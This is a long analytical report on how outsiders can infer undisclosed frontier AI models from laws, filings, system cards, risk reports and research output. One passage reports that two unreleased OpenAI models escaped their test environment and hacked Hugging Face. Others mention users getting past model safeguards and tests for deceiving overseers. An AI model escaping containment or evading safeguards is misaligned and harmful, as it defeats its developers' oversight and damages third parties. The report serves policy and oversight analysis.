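| EU AI Act | Model for the EU market above 10^25 operations | Two weeks after crossing the line or learning that it will | Notice no, list of models yes | Mostly not |
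| California, release report | Deployment of a model above 10^26 | Day of deployment | Yes | No |
| California, internal-use summary | Assessment of internal risk by a large developer | Three months, or the developer's own schedule | No | Yes, above 10^26 |
| California, incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only anonymous yearly totals | Yes, above 10^26 |
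| New York, incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No | Yes, above 10^26 |
| US executive order | Developer volunteers | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No | Only if the developer asks |

None of these regimes would reliably expose a secret state program. The EU exempts military systems, China's rules concern services for the public, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

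### Federal measures in 2026

The US federal government has no register of AI models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

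Because the order relies on tests of ability, it can cover dangerous models that the state laws would miss because their training took little computing power. But participation is voluntary, the tests are secret, and developers share their models under nondisclosure terms. The order also expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed 90 days of government access and that some people in the industry wanted 14 days.

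The public sees almost nothing of this process, but it is one more innocent explanation for a late release. A model that seems finished but is not released for a month may be with government testers.

On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign persons, including its own foreign staff. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with weaker abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Officials had reportedly learned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed selected partners and their foreign employees to use them again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5, according to the America First Policy Institute.

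This order was hard for outsiders to miss because customers suddenly lost a product. If an equivalent order covered a model used only inside the company, some foreign employees would lose access, and the public might never hear of it.

The controls may also have made secrecy more attractive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* suggested that American companies might now hesitate to show off their strongest models for fear of further intervention. This is speculation about motives. If it is right, government action against public models makes a long gap between releases somewhat more likely to mean that a company is hiding something, but also gives companies with nothing to hide a reason to release late.

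The administration then turned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These auditors could start about a year before those in Illinois. How much the auditors learn about unreleased models will depend on their contracts and on the standards. Safe Superintelligence is not one of the six companies.

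### The undisclosed-models loophole

The America First Policy Institute argues that the June measures missed the most important models. It estimates that the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

The executive order's 30 days of access begin only when a developer plans to release a model to others. According to a reportedly leaked copy of the letter, the export controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not their successors. A foreign employee barred from Mythos 5 could therefore still have used a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5". The institute cites reports that a successor finished training in late June and faced no controls.

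The central premise is that the danger starts with training. If spies steal a model the government has never seen, their country may gain better hacking tools than American defenders have. An employee could also misuse the model. On this view, a national security law should not wait until a model is released to apply, and that part of the argument is hard to dispute.

The institute offers three remedies. The mildest would use existing wording in the executive order, which lets developers ask whether a model "under development" qualifies for the framework. Agencies could interpret this to include access to undisclosed models. A stronger remedy would require the leading companies to hand over a new model as soon as it matched or beat their best existing one. The third is a regular report, perhaps monthly and either voluntary or compulsory, on the abilities of the best undisclosed model, the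 computing power used internally and any known security weaknesses.

In all three versions, the company's own best result on the government's classified tests would trigger the rule, so a company could not avoid it by altering a model slightly or by claiming that it did not plan to release that model.

There is a reasonable case that the gap is smaller than the word "loophole" suggests. If undisclosed models are two months ahead and the government gets its full 30 days, officials see a typical model about a month after the company's staff do. Some companies also go beyond the order. Government organizations tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it and before the order existed. The concern about a loophole is much stronger for a model that a company never intends to release, since the 30 days would then never begin.

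Developers test many snapshots of a model during training, and in a successful run each one may beat the last. Under the proposed trigger, a company might have to send the government a new disclosure every few weeks, or it might run the relevant tests less often to avoid this. Compulsory access would be hard to reconcile with the order's promise not to create a preclearance system, and every agency that holds a copy of a model gives spies another place to steal it from. After June, companies may also expect that showing the government a strong model will bring restrictions.

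These objections apply least to monthly reporting. It requires no copies of the model, dates each advance, and would expose a company whose best internal model had been far ahead of its products for a year. But the reports would go to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies, and the institute does not propose publishing them, so closing the loophole would help the government without giving the public any new evidence.

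### A line that capable models stay below

Lawmakers chose training compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before a run starts. It is also supposed to track capability, but Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cast serious doubt on that in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer.

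The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). California's definition also counts reinforcement learning, so the figure can fairly be compared with the legal threshold.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and a commenter under the same post thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could still be above 10^26, while several earlier Opus models were probably below it. If even one model is above that threshold, Anthropic remains a frontier developer and must publish a framework. But California's law requires release reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports only for the models above the threshold. It encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them to.

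Anthropic publishes system cards for its models voluntarily. Voluntary publication protects less against concealment than a legal requirement does, because a company can stop at any time without breaking the law.

A company may stay below 10^26 operations even if it has enough chips to exceed that threshold. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 10^25 in about three. The company might stay below 10^26 because its methods are efficient, because it uses the cluster for many smaller runs, or because it wants to avoid the paperwork. Outsiders cannot tell which, since companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

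Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the compute threshold alone could miss capable models and that the company had recommended lowering it to 10^25 FLOPs since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes its training is more efficient, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic deserves some credit for candor in asking for a rule it expects to hurt it more than its competitors, but it has data only on its own training and cannot know whether its claim about rivals is true.

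David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a proposed AI threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). He argues in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that it would burden small developers and so help the richest laboratories. The article puts leading models near 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

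That estimate appeared two days before Anthropic's disclosure and now looks much too high for many of its models. The worry about small developers is more serious, but a revenue test can address most of it. IT之家 describes the proposal as covering the models of large developers. If "large" still meant more than $500 million in revenue, the change would affect few small companies.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 2.1 years, or in about 1.3 years if the compute falls sixfold each year. Lawmakers who lowered the threshold tenfold would therefore have to lower it again after a year or two.

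Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year from January 1, 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer can check that a model is covered. Training compute is hard for outsiders to check. Kaplan discusses using pretraining loss instead, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. Loss improves when algorithms improve, so an efficient developer could not stay under a loss limit as easily as under a compute limit. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, and the company would still do the measuring.

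The EU can respond without changing its threshold, because the Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. However, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February 2026, based on an internal document, that the Commission had given the criteria for designation a low priority. The European threshold is still a tenth of the American ones, and it probably covers many of the Claude models that California's law does not cover.

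### Compliance so far

Little is publicly known about compliance, partly because the American laws are new. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and the state's announcement did not name any companies covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies have until January 1 to register, so nothing can be inferred from a company's absence from the register in December. California's first official report on critical safety incidents is due the same day but will contain only anonymous, combined information.

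The best-known accusation concerns OpenAI. In May 2026 the company published the framework that SB 53 requires, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers.

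OpenAI had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under an older framework, which has no category for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it was "confident" in its compliance. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The allegation looks plausible based on the published documents, but it concerns omissions from reports on publicly known models and provides no evidence that OpenAI was hiding a model.

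In July, two unreleased models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, although no rule, including California's SB 53, required it to, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Accounts differ on why the law did not cover the incident. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California found that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is understandable, because the law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and other harm usually has to involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Deceiving the developer can count without any injury, but only in some circumstances.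 McCandlish instead blamed reliance on the compute threshold. Both explanations may be right, but a lower compute threshold would not have been enough if the harm was too small to report.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for break-ins of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Either change would make officials more likely to learn of an internal model, but only after something had gone wrong.

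### Nine months without a filing

Suppose a well-known American developer has published a transparency report with each major model, then publishes none for nine months. It may have no new model, a new model that only its staff use, or a newly released model that was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and so needs no report.

To compare these explanations with invented numbers, suppose that 60 of 100 such developers would release a model above the line within nine months and report it. Another 12 would release one below the line without a report, and 20 would have nothing new. The remaining eight would keep a new model internal, five above the line and three below it. Forty developers would then have no filing, and eight of them (20%) would have a model that only their staff use. The lack of a filing therefore raises the probability of such a model from 8% to 20%, which is useful evidence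 but far from proof.

Anyone can improve on this estimate by checking the developer's product page. If the developer is selling a new model, the lack of a filing probably means that the model falls below the filing threshold or that the company broke the law. If there is no new product, 28 developers remain, and the probability of a hidden internal model rises to 8 in 28, or 29%. The public cannot learn much more from registers alone, because no published document distinguishes a company with no new model from one that has an undisclosed one.

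California's Office of Emergency Services could make a better estimate from the company's quarterly summaries. If these described each important internal model, an official would immediately recognize the five cases above 10^26 operations. If they described no such model, the company would be among the remaining 23 developers, three of which have a hidden model, so the probability would fall to 13%. Those three would remain because a model below 10^26 operations needs no summary.

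In reality the official would be less certain, because the law requires a summary of risk assessments but does not explicitly require a list of models. A vague summary might not reveal that the company had a new model.

The EU's AI Office could find some of the models that California misses. A company training a model with more than 10^25 operations for eventual sale in Europe should have notified the office, even if release was still months away. The office could also ask the company directly. But a company that meant to keep the model for its own research could claim an exemption, and this is the most important case for anyone looking for a hidden program.

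The other regimes would help less. New York's register would look the same whether or not the company had a new model. The NSA might know about the model, but only if the company had told it voluntarily. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might see a large developer's internal models. For a Chinese company, a missing entry in the public register would mean only that it had not filed a new service for mainland users. The regulator would not learn about internal models through the filing rules either.

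How seriously to take a gap in filings should depend on how often the developer normally files. A developer that files at random times, about once every three months on average, has only about a 5% chance of going nine months without a filing. If it averages one filing a year, the chance is 47%. A nine-month gap may therefore be normal for a company that releases its models in yearly generations.

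## System cards and risk reports

A system card is usually far more detailed than anything these laws require a company to file, and on launch day it is normally the best public account of what a model can do. System cards are weaker as evidence of a hidden program because companies publish them when they release models, so a model that is never released normally doesn't get one.

### What a card contains

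Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages, and most of them report tests. Testers checked whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, do AI research on its own, break into computer systems or deceive the people overseeing it. Scores on standard benchmarks show outsiders how far the model is ahead of its predecessor. Anthropic discloses less about how it built the model. It describes the makeup of the training data in one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets and data generated by other models.

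A system card is the developer's own assessment and can be wrong. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The June export controls followed reports that users could get around the model's safeguards.

Company rules partly explain why publication depends on release. The policy that applied to Mythos Preview required Anthropic to publish a new discussion of risks if it released a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, but not if it kept the model internal. A company with a highly capable secret model would therefore publish no card, just like a company with no new model. The missing card would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it would be almost no evidence either way.

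### A card without a general release

Anthropic loosened the link between system cards and general release on April 7, 2026, when it published the Mythos Preview card without making the model generally available. It noted that its policy had not required it to hold the model back. It published the card to document the model while it worked on safeguards for later models.

The card appeared 42 days after staff first got the model. A companion document, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), reports that in that time they used it heavily for coding, generating data and running long tasks with little supervision, including work on model training and security. Companies rarely publish this much about in-house use, and such detail is more useful than another benchmark score for judging a hidden program.

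The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because Anthropic could hardly have kept Mythos Preview's existence quiet. It was giving the model to organizations that maintain important software, and it announced the project publicly. A model with no outside users is a harder test of openness, which Anthropic faced in August.

### Models 1 and 2

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), dated August 14, assesses the dangers from the company's models, including some it has not released. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Because the schedule does not depend on launches, a risk report can reveal a model that would never get a system card.

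The August report revealed two models, called Model 1 and Model 2. SiliconANGLE calls both successors to Mythos 5, which suggests that both are better. But the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and says Anthropic does not expect to use it widely even in-house. His account is more detailed, and it suggests that Model 1 is an ordinary experiment.

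Model 2 matters more. Anthropic called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks. Staff use it heavily to write code and generate training data, and the company has no current plans to release it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a more qualified description from the same report, in which Model 2 is better than Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and "overall slightly more capable".

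One of the two measurements Anthropic gave uses CoBench, a set of 449 real research and engineering problems from inside the company. 吕 (2026) reports in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%.

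If each problem counts once as solved or unsolved, these scores correspond to 282, 246 and 226 solved problems. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.3 percentage points. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is therefore much too large to be luck, but luck could easily explain the odd result that Mythos Preview beat its successor by 4.5 points.

The other measurement is Anthropic's version of a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Model 2 scores only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on it, with a wide margin of error. thezvi equates this with roughly a month of progress but thinks the estimate is too low, and presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes. The evidence does not support a lead that large. Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which is consistent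 with either a modest gain or a big one. A model trained mainly for the company's own research could do much better on CoBench and barely better elsewhere.

The true gap could still be larger than Anthropic knows. Axios quotes the company's admission that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A company whose tests have become too easy can understate a hidden model's strength without meaning to.

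### Redactions and delays

Anthropic removes some text from the public versions of these documents. In April it said this text could help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. Footnotes show where some of the text was removed. Anthropic showed the full text to its technical staff and an internal stress-testing team, and planned to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. By August it had revised its policy on the scope of redactions.

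Outside review is a better check than footnotes. Anthropic gave METR non-public material on one section of its February *Risk Report* (2026), about the risks of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In August, thezvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an outside review of the new report but had not done so. Without such a review, the public has only Anthropic's word that Model 2 was its strongest model.

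The report covered the period up to July 15, so the public learned of Model 2 at least 30 days late. Staff must have had the model for some time before that date, so the actual delay was longer. The schedule also allows delays of four to seven months if reports come every three to six months, each stops a month before publication, and staff start using a model just after a cutoff.

Anthropic continued to publish other documents normally during this delay. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24, nine days after the cutoff and three weeks before the company disclosed Model 2. The card's summary compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, which it calls "our most capable general-access model". Anthropic needed the qualifier "general-access" because Mythos 5, which was already publicly known, was stronger than Fable 5. The qualifier is therefore not a clear sign of a hidden model, though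 it can look like one in hindsight.

Anthropic also disclosed failures that it had good reason to keep quiet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run for some users for eleven months, until April 2026. 吕 explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched them off for about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting had also switched off logging, so normal monitoring missed the problem. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

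This makes it more believable that the report was candid about models too. thezvi took it as moderately good news for the same reason, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. 吕 gives a less flattering explanation for the disclosure of Model 2 in particular, arguing that Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, used risk to advertise its models' power and show investors that it was still at the frontier. Anthropic could have wanted both to be candid and to impress investors. A company trying to impress investors would also have a reason to exaggerate, but Anthropic's description of the model was restrained.

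### Late and missing cards at other developers

A missing card looks suspicious until one checks how often other companies have published late or not at all. The best-known cases from 2024 and 2025 are these:

| Model | Release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | System card, August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | Safety tests in a journal article, September 2025 | About 8 months |
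| OpenAI deep research | February 2, 2025 | System card, February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Short model card, mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Meta Llama 4 | April 5, 2025 | Model card with little on dangerous abilities | None |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card | – |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Model card, August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

Google said that its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that documentation would follow. When Google published the model card, critics found it short on detail, and in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international safety pledge. A rush to launch is a likelier explanation for the delay than a stronger secret Google model, since no such model has come to light.

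Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser to xAI, said shortly after the launch of Grok 4 that the company had tested it for dangerous abilities. The card xAI published in August included results from such tests. The company was slow to publish, but there is no sign that it delayed to protect another model.

When Meta launched Llama 4, it also announced Behemoth, a larger model with about two trillion parameters that was still in training. It then postponed Behemoth's release, reportedly because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Behemoth never got a full card, apparently because its performance was disappointing, so a missing card can mean that a model is too weak to release.

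The Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical paper with R1 and let anyone download the model. The paper left out safety tests, which appeared only in the version that the journal *Nature* published after peer review. The omission hid very little about R1, because outsiders could run their own tests from the first day. The omission also fits a wider habit among Chinese developers of describing training methods in detail and saying less about dangerous abilities. Alibaba's paper on its Qwen3 models, for example, came out about two weeks after the models and dealt mostly with training and performance.

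OpenAI is the most instructive case because it had stronger unreleased models during all three of its lapses. While the GPT-4o card was late, the company was developing the reasoning model it later released as o1, which Reuters reported on in July 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Deep research ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. Two days before releasing o3, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model.

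A late system card from OpenAI is no evidence of a hidden model, because OpenAI almost always has a stronger model in preparation, whether its cards are late or on time. It published the card for deep research late, on February 25, 2025, and two days later released GPT-4.5 with a card on the same day. OpenAI had the stronger o3 model on both dates but had not yet released it.

Critics noticed these cases because something was missing, so we can't use them to estimate how common late cards are. But respectable companies have gone three months without publishing a card for a major product. Since January 2026, California has required a report at release for some models, so a complete omission should now be rarer and more surprising.

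### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by Wan, Klyman and colleagues in December 2025, provides a broader baseline. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each specified fact a company discloses about its leading model, such as the source of its training data, the computing power used in training or how people use the product. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

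The real fall is much smaller than the difference between these figures. The researchers changed the indicators between the two editions, adding new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use, so a company could lose points even if it still published everything it had before. They also scored a different group of companies. The 2024 group included very open projects such as BigCode, which scored 85. The newcomers in 2025 included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI scored 14.

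Nine companies appeared in both editions, and their average fell only from about 55 to 49. IBM's rise from 64 to 95 kept it from falling further, as the other eight lost about 11 points on average. That 11-point loss is a better estimate of the trend than the headline drop of 18, though the change of criteria affects it too.

A falling transparency score is not a good sign of a hidden frontier model. Mistral, a French developer, fell furthest, from 55 to 18, but it is unlikely to be hiding such a model because it has far less computing power than its American rivals. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Competition and embarrassment are enough to explain these drops. Meta, for example, published a long technical paper on Llama 3 but not on Llama 4, which had a poor reception.

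The index also scores disclosure about products, so a company could get full marks while hiding a much stronger model. IBM, which had no frontier model to hide, scored highest. Anthropic scored a middling 46, but eight months later it published more about an unreleased model than a perfect score would have required.

### Four signals

When a developer releases a model without a system card, the omission is weak evidence about whether another model exists, because the released model is already public. The two could be connected if the product is a cheaper copy of a secret model, since a full card might force the company to mention the original. To use invented numbers, if 12% of developers with a hidden program skip a card and 10% of the others do, a missing card raises the estimated chance of a hidden program from 5% to 5.9%. Before drawing any conclusion, an observer should check whether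 the company regards the product as a minor update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

A late card is even weaker evidence. Companies launch in a hurry, and the people who write the card are often still running tests. A delay of three weeks or even three months falls within the range above, so its likelihood ratio should be about 1. The card is worth reading closely once it arrives because it may give the date when staff first used the model. Outsiders could calculate the 42-day gap for Mythos Preview only because Anthropic included February 24 in the card.

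When a system card becomes less detailed, which details were removed matters more than how many. A company that stops describing its training data is probably worried about competitors or copyright lawsuits. Dropping only the date of first internal use, the results on automated AI research and the comparisons with earlier models would be more suspicious, because these details would help an outsider estimate what the company has in-house. If 20% of developers with a hidden program made such selective cuts and 5% of the others did, seeing these cuts would raise an initial 5% estimate that a developer has a hidden program to about 17%.

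Even selective cuts can have innocent reasons. A developer may drop a test because every new model gets nearly full marks, a problem Anthropic has already reported. It may also move the material to another document. OpenAI's alleged failure to assign its promised risk tiers probably happened because it had not yet updated its documents to match its promises, although it looks like a selective cut.

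The strongest of the four signals would be a risk report that stops covering internal models after earlier editions had included them. A developer would have to do this to hide a stronger model, and would have few other reasons to. If 30% of developers with a hidden program made this change and 3% of the others did, the estimated probability of a hidden program would rise from 5% to about 34%. The signal exists only for developers whose earlier reports covered internal models.

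Silence about stronger internal models may also have ordinary causes. The company may have just released its best model and have nothing stronger on the cutoff date. It may decide that naming internal models attracts thieves, or, if it is publicly traded, its lawyers may want it to say less about future products. An explicit statement that no stronger model exists would be better evidence than silence, because a false statement would be much harder to defend later.

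Anthropic's next risk report should appear by mid-February 2027 if the company keeps to its schedule, so its absence in early December is not evidence that Anthropic is withholding it. In November, Mills reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. If that is the company's view, its next report should cover the unreleased models. A report that described only products already on sale would conflict with both Mills's sources and the spokesperson's statement.

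### Why openness can look like secrecy

After August 14, newspapers and newsletters reported that Anthropic had a stronger model it did not plan to sell. A company with an equally strong secret model but no risk report would not have drawn such coverage. Counting known unreleased models would therefore make a company that discloses them look more secretive than one that does not.

Suppose that two companies each have an internal model stronger than their products half the time. One publishes a report every six months and always discloses any such model, while the other discloses nothing. Over five years, the first company will be the subject of about five stories about hidden models and the second of none, even though both had them equally often. When the first company reports no such model, an observer can lower the estimated chance that it has one from 50% to nearly zero, but the estimate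 for the second company stays at 50%.

The same bias makes marked redactions look worse than text a company never wrote, and a published safety failure look worse than one nobody outside the company has heard about. To correct for it, an observer should ask what each company would have published if it had the model in question, and compare companies only where the answers are similar.

A company's disclosure is also evidence about its rivals. Other companies can also train experimental models and keep some of them for internal work, so the news of Model 2 should have raised estimates of OpenAI's and Google's internal models as well. thezvi called Model 2 "the world's likely best model", which may have been true, but this compared Anthropic's best internal model with what other companies had chosen to reveal. OpenAI also had unreleased models that summer, including two that had just broken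 into Hugging Face.

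## Research papers: what a fall in publication shows

Companies publish research papers whether or not they have a model to launch, so a fall in publication could reveal work that no system card or filing covers. But the total number of papers is a poor guide, because AI companies have become more secretive about their best models for commercial reasons and the usual counts are too crude to show that one company is publishing less. It is more suspicious when a company suddenly stops publishing on one subject but still employs its specialists in it.

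### How to count a company's papers

Many counts of papers use author affiliations from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. These preprints can appear months or years before the journal versions, but software often cannot identify where the authors work.

For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 papers from 2021 to 2025 in arXiv's artificial intelligence category. They used a language model to label each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. For 2025, 16,462 of the 44,832 papers (37%) remained unknown. The researchers checked 50 unknown papers from each year by hand and found that 38% of the 2025 sample had a company author. If that share holds for all the unknown papers from 2025, companies took part in 36% of that year's papers, compared with 22% based on the labels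 alone.

Such small samples make the correction unreliable. The number of papers written only by companies grew 56% from 2023 to 2024 by the original labels, and 105% after the correction. The figures differ because industry papers in the unknown sample rose from three (about 6%) in 2023 to seven (14%) in 2024.

An observer interested in one company can avoid some of these errors by searching for its name. But laboratories merge and change names, and staff may list the parent company as their affiliation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts DeepMind's models under Google for this reason. A person searching only for "DeepMind" could mistake a change in the listed affiliation for a fall in output.

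Counting papers at the main conferences gives a cleaner list, because every paper has passed peer review, but it misses anything a company posts only on its own website. The five leading conferences have also grown, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). If a company had published 60 papers at them in each of those years, its share would have fallen from 5% to 0.5% with no change in its output.

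Counts of company papers also depend on how joint papers are credited. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, studied about 9,000 papers with published code and found that company researchers appear mostly in mixed teams with academics. If a university student is the first author, a count of first authors leaves the company out. Counting last authors, who are often the senior researchers, has the same problem when a professor supervised the work. Counting every paper with at least one company author can overstate the company's role, since one employee among 20 authors is enough.

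The AI Index reports that industry's contribution to the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Yet it also credits Google with seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft with five. The six are evidently papers that companies wrote without university partners, so the fall may partly reflect more joint work with universities. Citations also take years to build up, so the 2024 list could still change.

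Following named researchers over time avoids most of these problems and is the only method that can show who has stopped publishing. It is laborious, because many researchers share a name and someone has to check where each one works.

The number of publications counted for a single company can vary severalfold depending on the definition of a publication. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) found 59 research posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, while *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) collected 180 publications and 424 web articles by the company from 2015 to 2025. A comparison between years is reliable only if the source and definition stay the same.

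### Industry's output as a whole

No large study shows companies abandoning research papers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that big companies may be moving publication to their own channels.

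That is possible, but the decline is small and the measure is narrow. If the conferences accepted 22% more papers in 2022 than in 2020, companies funded the same number in both years. Papers by a company's own staff may not acknowledge any funder. The database also lacked NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, so the researchers substituted another. The data end in 2022, before most of the secrecy relevant here.

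Maganur and Kejriwal's figures are more recent and show no retreat from publishing. Papers written only by companies rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, and their share of the total stayed just under 6%. The share of papers that companies wrote with others seems to have fallen from 20% to 17%, but the fall disappears once the hand-checked samples are included.

A change at one developer can easily go unnoticed in these totals. If a company that wrote 50 papers a year had published none in 2025, the number of company-only papers would still have grown by about a third. The totals mostly count papers from thousands of firms that will never train a frontier model.

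Some important AI developers have never relied on conferences to publish their research. Gnewuch and Ruas name OpenAI and Mistral among the companies that mostly publish through their own channels, so having few conference papers is normal for them.

The clearest change is that companies leave more out of their papers and reports. According to the AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with open-source code. A count of papers would not show this change, because a report without those details still counts as one paper.

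### What companies now hold back

The best-documented change of policy is at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in an open paper in 2017.

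Google DeepMind's reported motive for withholding research was competition with companies such as OpenAI. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says the withheld work included results in which Google's models did worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company may therefore also withhold a paper because its model is disappointing.

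DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that the new process told researchers early what they could publish, according to the blog joshuaberkowitz.us. Both accounts can be true, since a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that competitors most want. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The report is reasonably well sourced, but the many articles on the policy all rely on it and should count as one piece of evidence.

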